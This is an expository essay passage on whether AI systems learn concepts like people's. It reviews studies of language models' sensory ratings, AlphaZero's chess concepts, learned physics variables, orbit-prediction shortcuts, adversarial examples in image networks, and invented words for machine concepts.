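GPT-3 might have copied similar diagrams from its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. In a rotated world, the top of the grid might be "east" and the right-hand side "south". No ordinary map looks like this, but the compass points keep their usual order, so the bottom must be "west". If the labels are scrambled at random, the remaining ones can't be worked out from the examples. Patel and Pavlick did the same with colours by rotating the numerical codes that the colour words stood for. GPT-3 did much better on the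 rotated worlds than on the scrambled ones, as one would expect if it had learned how the words relate to each other and needed only a few examples to match them to the new directions or colour codes.

### Six kinds of sensation

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023; journal version 2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a similarity-rating task of the kind psychologists give people. Each model saw three examples of human ratings, then read descriptions of two stimuli, such as two colours, and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these ratings with people's.

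| Stimuli | Best correlation between a model and people |
|---|---|
| 25 tones of different pitch | 0.92 |
| 8 tones of different loudness | 0.89 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 |
| 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| 10 tastes, such as sugar and quinine | 0.54 |
| 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The human ratings of pitch and consonants were new, so the models couldn't have read them. The researchers also measured how well one half of the raters agreed with the other, and found a correlation of 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. Given that level of agreement, the best model did about as well as could be expected on both.

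Some of the match may come from the descriptions. Pitch, loudness and colour, which can all be specified with numbers, had the three highest scores. The colours were given as hex codes, which state how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Engineers chose those three lights to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye, so the codes leave out the ultraviolet that a bee would see. A model that does arithmetic with hex codes is therefore using a description based on human vision.

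The results for pitch are harder to explain by arithmetic. People hear two notes an octave apart (one at twice the frequency of the other) as more alike than some notes that are closer together. All three models showed the same jump in similarity at the octave. But books about music discuss octaves at length, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings.

### Words about smelling and kicking

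Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions that people had followed to rate a broad set of 4,442 words on 18 scales. The scales included how pleasant each thing is, how easy it is to imagine, how much one experiences it through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body), and how much one experiences it by moving the mouth, hands, legs and other parts of the body.

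| Scales | GPT-3.5's correlation with people | GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median of 7) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models matched people at more than 0.90 on whether a word is good or bad. They did much worse on the senses and on movement, as the embodiment argument predicts.

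Individual people also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared one run of a model with one person. GPT-4 matched people as closely as they matched each other on four of the six senses and on hand movements, but less closely on hearing, smell and the other kinds of movement.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) later extended the comparison to more models in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The added models included Google's PaLM and Gemini, according to a news release from the Hong Kong university that took part (PolyU, 2025). The match with people was again closest on the scales that don't involve the senses, weaker on the senses and weakest on movement. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on the scales related to sight.

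It is less certain that training on images caused GPT-4's improvement. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked to sight, and the correlation between a scale's link to sight and the improvement was 0.77. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour, and pictures are of little help with pitch. They attribute the gain to more and better text. OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, and researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Both of these studies assume it was, while Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, describe the version they used as trained only on text. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only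 in whether they were trained on images.

A low score might also mean that a model has the information but doesn't use it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that, in a recent study, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The adjustment that made image networks more human-like also worked by giving them more human judgements.

Newer and larger models have narrowed some of these gaps. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' sensory ratings were more like people's, although GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and bodily sensation higher than people do. Letting the model choose what to mention is a harder test. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models, including some of the most advanced of the time, to list properties of abstract concepts, as psychologists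 had earlier asked people to do. People's lists include sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between people and the models in how they tied abstract concepts to such experience.

The same researchers used sparse autoencoders to examine Google's Gemma models and found features related to the senses, inner states and social life. So the models represent these things, but they use them differently from people when nobody asks about them directly. Similarly, the blind participants knew the colours of vegetables but didn't sort them by colour.

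### One task for both kinds of learner

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and being colourful served a purpose for only one object in each pair.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects whose colours serve a purpose. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated with the sighted group's at 0.59, and a sighted person's at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5. In a finer test, the researchers compared only the differences within each pair of objects. GPT-4's differences correlated with the blind group's at 0.60 but with the sighted group's at only 0.23, which is too weak to distinguish from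 chance with 30 pairs.

This is some evidence that learning about colour from language produces a recognisable pattern, whether the learner is a person or a model. But the evidence comes from one task and one model, and the blind and sighted groups also matched each other at 0.51.

GPT-4 can report that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink, while many blind people are unsure what color bananas are. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A model trained on that much text can pick up facts that people rarely mention, whereas a person learns from far less and has to fill the gaps by reasoning. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about a maker's intentions as people do or imitates the results of such reasoning from memory.

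A blind person also has a body and has felt round things, so "round" means something to them beyond its links to other words. They can also ask questions and find out that they were wrong. A text-only model's training includes no equivalent of touch.

When the researchers asked why an instruction manual would have so few colours, GPT-4's answer began, "Most I've seen". GPT-4 hadn't seen any manuals, but it had learned from sentences written by people who had.

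### Perception at second hand

That answer illustrates the main objection to using language models as examples of learners with different senses, which is that the model learned from the writing of people who had already looked at the world and grouped what they saw. Marjieh and colleagues make a similar point with a story about explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants have died out, leaving only a huge archive of text. The explorers might learn a good deal about how the inhabitants perceived the world, but they would be learning about the inhabitants' senses, so it would be no surprise if their reconstruction matched the inhabitants' own view.

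When a language model places red near orange, the result shows how much information about human colour vision text preserves. It doesn't independently confirm that this is the natural way to arrange colours, because the model learned the arrangement from what people wrote. Marjieh and colleagues don't claim that it does. They call their results a lower bound on the perceptual information that one can extract from language.

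*Language writ large* suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding may come from constraints built into human language, which become visible only in very large amounts of text. If so, the models have learned something of how we organise concepts, as well as facts.

Blind people also learn about colour second-hand, and nobody concludes that their concept of colour isn't their own. This is a fair reply to someone who says that a language model can't have a concept because it got it from text, since we all got most of our concepts of distant countries, atoms and historical figures that way. But whether a learner has a concept is a separate question from whether it would have arrived at the concept without us, and only the second bears on whether different experience leads to different concepts.

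Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome language models as a tool for separating what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute. The models can do this only in part, because a text-only model shows what a learner without senses can get from language, but not what language would contain if nobody had senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if models with and without sensory grounding have measurably the same concepts, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the questions at hand. But for a model trained on human text, such a result might mean only that the text already reflects what its writers learned through their senses.

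Learning from text pulls a model towards human concepts, so a close match is expected and is weaker evidence than a difference. Where a model still differs, as on movement, it is probably missing something about the human concept. People seldom write down how they shift their weight to kick a ball, because their readers know this from experience. The method can also produce differences, since researchers ask a model without a body how much it experiences something with its feet, and it has to guess what a person would say.

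A language model's experience differs from ours in some respects and is very similar in others. The model has no senses or body, and it takes in the world as a sequence of words. But those words come from people, who saw the world with human eyes, at human scale, and wrote about what mattered to them. A heat camera in an empty building would record data less like human experience, even though it detects light and a language model doesn't.

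### An experiment without the inheritance

To test whether different experience leads to different concepts, researchers would need a learner whose data had not passed through human senses or human choices. They could place heat cameras at random spots in a forest, aim them in random directions and let them record at random times. They could then train a network from scratch, without captions, to predict the next picture.

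Human categories can influence a network through its design, because engineers usually keep designs that do well at tasks such as naming objects in photographs. To avoid this in the forest experiment, the researchers would have to choose the design only by how well it predicts heat. They would also train a second set of networks, with the same design, on images from ordinary cameras in the same places. Each set would need several networks, because even networks trained on identical data differ from one another. The researchers could then attribute any difference between the sets beyond this variation to sensing heat rather than visible light.

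The comparison would also have to use things that both kinds of camera can detect, and cases that were not used to fit a translation. A deer is warm, moves and has a visible outline, so both networks could form a category for it. Flowers that differ only in colour would be an unfair test of the heat network.

Researchers could test the role of text separately by creating a real version of the explorers' archive. Networks can develop their own colour words when they have to communicate. Researchers could give one group of these networks cameras like human eyes and another group cameras that detect ultraviolet, as a bee's eyes do, and save everything each group wrote. They could then train a text-only network on each archive. If each text-only network arranged colours as the group that wrote its archive did, text would have conveyed that group's perception to a network that cannot see. If both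 arrived at the same arrangement, the cause would have to be something the archives share, such as the flowers themselves or the design of the networks.

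## Machines that do well with concepts unlike ours

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, relied less on human data than any image or language model does. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves, and became stronger than any person. People supplied the rules and designed the network, but AlphaZero never saw a human game. Because it judges positions so well, researchers have studied its network to find out how far a successful learner has to share our concepts.

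A machine that does well at a task may be re-describing our variables in different units or combinations. It may have found a new concept that lets it do something people can't. Or it may rely on shortcuts, which work in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. For example, relying on the darkness of a mug's glaze failed when someone poured iced water into a black mug. We can't tell from a high score which of these the machine is using.

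### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with a prediction of the game's result. The search uses these to explore how play might continue. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search selected and the actual results of the games.

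McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, from whether a player is in check to how safe the king is. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that judges positions by rules people wrote, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they fitted a probe, a linear rule that calculates the concept's value from the numbers in one layer of the network. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. This is the translation test in one direction, from AlphaZero to people, and it allows only simple rules.

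They scored most of the probes by

*r*² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always guessing the average)

A preprint of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an *r*² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score, halfway through the trained network's 20 layers. An *r*² of 0.75 means that the probe's total squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. The *r*² was very low early in training, so AlphaZero had learned to put this information in a form that a simple rule could use. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece affected AlphaZero's predictions. The values settled close to those that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen and three for a knight.

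In chess, AlphaZero and human players have the same rules and goal, so the natural abstraction hypothesis and the convergent abstraction hypothesis would both predict some agreement between their concepts. For example, a queen can usually reach more squares than a knight, whoever is playing.

The overlap with human concepts was far from complete. The probes couldn't find some concepts at all, especially ones about pawns. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the combined worth of a player's pieces) became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activity of the later layers into recurring parts, without looking for any particular concept, and couldn't explain most of the parts.

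Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but McGrath and colleagues point out that a network may use information early on and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple rule can't read. People may also forget information after using it, such as the individual prices on a restaurant bill once they have added up the total.

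A probe can also do well when the network lacks the human concept but records something that nearly always accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues got some idea of what the network was recording by looking at the probe's worst errors. In twelve positions, the probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen, usually partway through an exchange of pieces. The two programs' scores differ partly because the programs handle exchanges differently. Stockfish has separate code that follows an exchange to its end, so its scoring rules don't need to look ahead. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the moves that follow.

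Separate copies of AlphaZero can also learn to favor different moves. In a popular opening called the Ruy Lopez, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a probability nearly as high. When two options are equally good, the random starting weights seem to determine which one AlphaZero favors.

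### Chess ideas that people had missed

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for useful ideas in AlphaZero that were absent from human play. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice probably depended on something it had learned late in training.

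For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights *v*, with one weight for each unit in a layer of the network, and looked for the list that made

|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … as small as possible, with *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's state after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its state after *t* moves of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there are two units, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 4) and then (2, 5) along the rejected one. After each move, the first unit is higher on the chosen line than on the rejected one, and the second is lower, so a concept that uses only the first unit meets the condition and one that uses only the second does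 not. Keeping the weights small favours concepts that involve few units. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected other positions that met the same condition. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Versions trained on positions from a single concept improved more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

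The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's list of weights from the main patterns in the network's states during grandmasters' games, and again from those during AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

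Novelty in this sense is relative to the games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters understood but rarely had a chance to use could still count as new.

Four grandmasters, who all held or had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They first attempted a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

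| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in eighteen. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, would help separate this effect from learning a particular concept.

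In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king less safe, so the apparently wasted move helps White. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced.

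Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which positions, while AlphaZero connects ideas and positions differently. The first version of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also considers differences in goals, time and computing power. On this evidence, AlphaZero's concepts are new combinations and weightings of familiar ideas. They are more than new descriptions of what players already knew, because they led to strong moves that world-class players had missed. People can follow these concepts, but the study's filter for teachability would have removed many that people couldn't follow.

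In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After Go programs became stronger than people, the professionals' decisions improved and they tried new moves more often. They may have memorised some of the programs' moves without understanding them, but the new moves also tended to be good.

Programs of this kind can have weaknesses that people don't. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person and also learned by playing against itself. Their program beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, mainly by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo treated as safe. Amateurs have since used the same trick. KataGo's concept of safety is good enough for superhuman play in nearly every game, but it is a shortcut that can fail on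 ring-shaped groups.

### Variables for a filmed pendulum

A machine's variables are easier to compare with ours in physics, because we know which ones we would use. A swinging pendulum has two variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, has four.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained networks to predict what would happen next in videos of moving objects. The networks received no information about angles or speeds. They had to compress each short clip into a list of numbers and predict the next frames from that list alone.

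The researchers then estimated the fewest numbers needed to describe the system. One way to do this is to count the recorded states within a certain distance of a given state and see how the count grows with distance. If the states lie along a line, doubling the distance roughly doubles the count. On a surface the count goes up fourfold, and in four dimensions sixteenfold. According to Columbia's announcement, the estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, fairly close to the correct answer of four. A second network then compressed the list to that many variables.

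Two of the four variables roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't identify the other two. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

There are endless ways to describe the same motion. Suppose a single pendulum is at an angle of 10 degrees and moving at 4 degrees per second. A network could store the sum of these numbers, 14, and their difference, 6. The angle is then (14 + 6)/2 and the speed is (14 − 6)/2, so no information is lost. If the double pendulum's four variables are enough to predict its motion, the arms' speeds must be computable from them, since two double pendulums in the same position but with different speeds will move differently. The unidentified variables are therefore probably mixtures of familiar ones.

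Chen and colleagues tested this kind of translation on the single pendulum. A fitted rule recovered the angle from the network's two variables with an average error of about 6 degrees. When they used a standard statistical method to reduce the networks' longer lists to two numbers, the error was 20 degrees for one list and 63 for the other. So the network's two variables approximately re-describe ours. The argument is weaker for the fire and lava lamp the researchers also filmed, because nobody has a short list of the right variables to compare with the network's.

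Variables that contain the same information may not be equally easy to use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that, without extra constraints, networks of this kind arrange a system's states in a highly disorganised way. When the researchers also required the variables to change smoothly, the networks produced orderly paths that were easier to analyse. Some of the strangeness of the original variables may therefore have come from training that rewarded only accurate prediction.

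### Two theories of the same motion

Separately trained networks can also learn different theories of the same motion. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), Xinghong Fu, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained many copies of a network on standard physics problems, using different random starting weights to represent different scientists. Each copy had to summarise a system in a single quantity and calculate the motion from how that quantity varied.

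Physicists have two well-known theories of this form. For a mass of 1 on a spring, with position *x*, speed *v* and a suitable choice of units, the energy of movement is ½*v*² and the energy stored in the spring is ½*x*². The Hamiltonian theory uses their sum and the Lagrangian theory uses their difference:

*H* = ½*v*² + ½*x*²

*L* = ½*v*² − ½*x*²

The two theories use different rules to get from the quantity to the motion, but both give an acceleration of −*x*. Anyone who has one quantity can calculate the other, since *H* is *v* times the rate at which *L* changes with *v*, minus *L*. In this example, *H* is *v*² − (½*v*² − ½*x*²), which simplifies to ½*v*² + ½*x*².

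Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. Their networks tended to learn something like the Hamiltonian theory when trained only on simple systems, and something like the Lagrangian theory when more complicated ones were added. Training on more systems generally made the networks agree more, although they sometimes split into groups with different theories. In early tests, larger networks also agreed more.

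The researchers judged agreement by how closely the networks' internal activity was correlated, and counted how many networks had learned each theory. But they didn't search rigorously for the exact formula each network had learned, and they think some theories may lie on the boundary between the two types. Where a network has learned one of the textbook theories, its variable is a re-description, and the choice between the two is a harmless case of underdetermination. The networks shared a design that pushed them towards theories of this form, so their agreement doesn't show that a very different learner would find either one.

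### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were extremely accurate.

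To find out what the network's predictions were based on, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a little information about a new task and looked at how it extrapolated. A student who understands gravity and is given the force on a planet at a few points should be able to work out the force elsewhere. The researchers trained the network further on a few examples of forces, then had it predict others.

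The network's predictions were poor. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the network's answers was nonsensical and included the sine of the reciprocal of another sine. Samples from different solar systems also produced different formulas.

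The network did have the information it needed. For any one planet, force is proportional to acceleration, which a researcher could calculate from three successive positions in the network's input. If a planet moves 10 units in one step and 9 in the next along the same line, its acceleration is −1 unit per step squared. But the probe measures whether the network's own way of organising orbits makes gravity easy to learn.

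Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned shortcuts specific to predicting orbits. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. Grouping boards this way is enough to name a legal move, but not to work out who is winning. The theorems on agents and world-models don't rule out such shortcuts, because they don't show which variables an agent uses.

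The orbit network's method can fairly be called a shortcut, even though Kepler also managed without gravity, because it is a worse account of how things move than Newton's law. The two may predict the orbits in the training data equally well, but Newton's law also applies to tides, falling apples and spacecraft. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying world-model.

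### Features that people don't notice

Changing each pixel in a photograph of a dog by an amount too small for a person to notice can often make an image network mistake the dog for a frog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. At first, many treated these errors as faults in the networks. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the errors happen because networks use real patterns in photographs that people don't see.

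They defined a feature as a function *f* that gives each picture *x* a number. If *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, then

usefulness = average of *y* × *f*(*x*)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*), over all allowed small changes *δ*

The shape of an animal's ears might have a usefulness of 0.8, which falls only to 0.6 when someone tampers with the pixels. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.7 that falls to −0.4, so it is a good guide to untouched photographs but misleading in altered ones. Training a network only to be right about untouched photographs does not penalize it for using the texture.

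Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people couldn't see but that caused a network to misclassify them. They then labelled each photograph with the network's mistake. In one version, every dog was labelled "frog", every frog was labelled "horse", and so on through ten categories, so every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called dogs frogs. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, which also occur in ordinary photographs.

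This was strong evidence that some features people miss help predict what a photograph shows. But later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also be made without such useful features, so some of the errors are just faults. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the hidden features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. That makes the features look more like shortcuts for one type of training than concepts people ought to learn.

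People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people looked at two altered copies of the same picture and chose, for example, which was more like a cat. They were slightly more likely than chance to pick the copy that the researchers had altered to make a neural network classify it as a cat. This held even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

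In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to make a network's errors more like ours. They gave it several copies of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, with added noise. To fool such a network, a change should have to work at every resolution, as it would for a person who sees an object from near and far. When they altered pictures to fool the network, the changes often looked like the object the network then identified. The network also resisted attacks well without being trained on pictures altered to fool it.

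Later that year, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that much of this resistance came from noise and averaging that made good attacks hard to find. Stronger attacks removed most of the resistance without using larger changes. The network could therefore also make errors that did not look sensible.

Training networks on altered pictures is still the more reliable method, and it has improved. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy against a standard set of attacks on small photographs, and estimated that larger networks and more data would raise this to at most about 90%. They estimated that people would also get only about 90% right, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the original object. As networks approach that limit, a mismatch between a network's answer and the label becomes weaker evidence that the network sees the picture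 differently from us.

### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, so the nearest English word for a machine's concept will misdescribe it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), they propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines don't quite share. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to tell the listener something. The proposal resembles Kuhn's answer to Davidson about learning words like "phlogiston".

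A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can add a word by adding a list. They adjust only the new list until requests containing the word produce the intended kind of answer. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

Both words show that a person can teach a machine a new word. But they stand for ideas that people already have, so they don't show that a person can learn a machine's concept in the same way.

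Later in 2025, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to explain such words in ordinary English. They then tested each explanation by putting it into a request in place of the new word, and some had the same effect. They also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affect the model much as the new word does, although a person would see no connection between the two. An explanation can therefore have the intended effect on the model without telling a person what the word means.

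The chess study, which used no new words, is better evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. The grandmasters learned from examples, as children learn most of their first words. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need its own term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. They admit that even to them, it isn't obvious what some of the puzzles for a single concept have in common. They also never told the grandmasters which puzzles went together, so we don't yet know whether the players could sort new positions as AlphaZero does.
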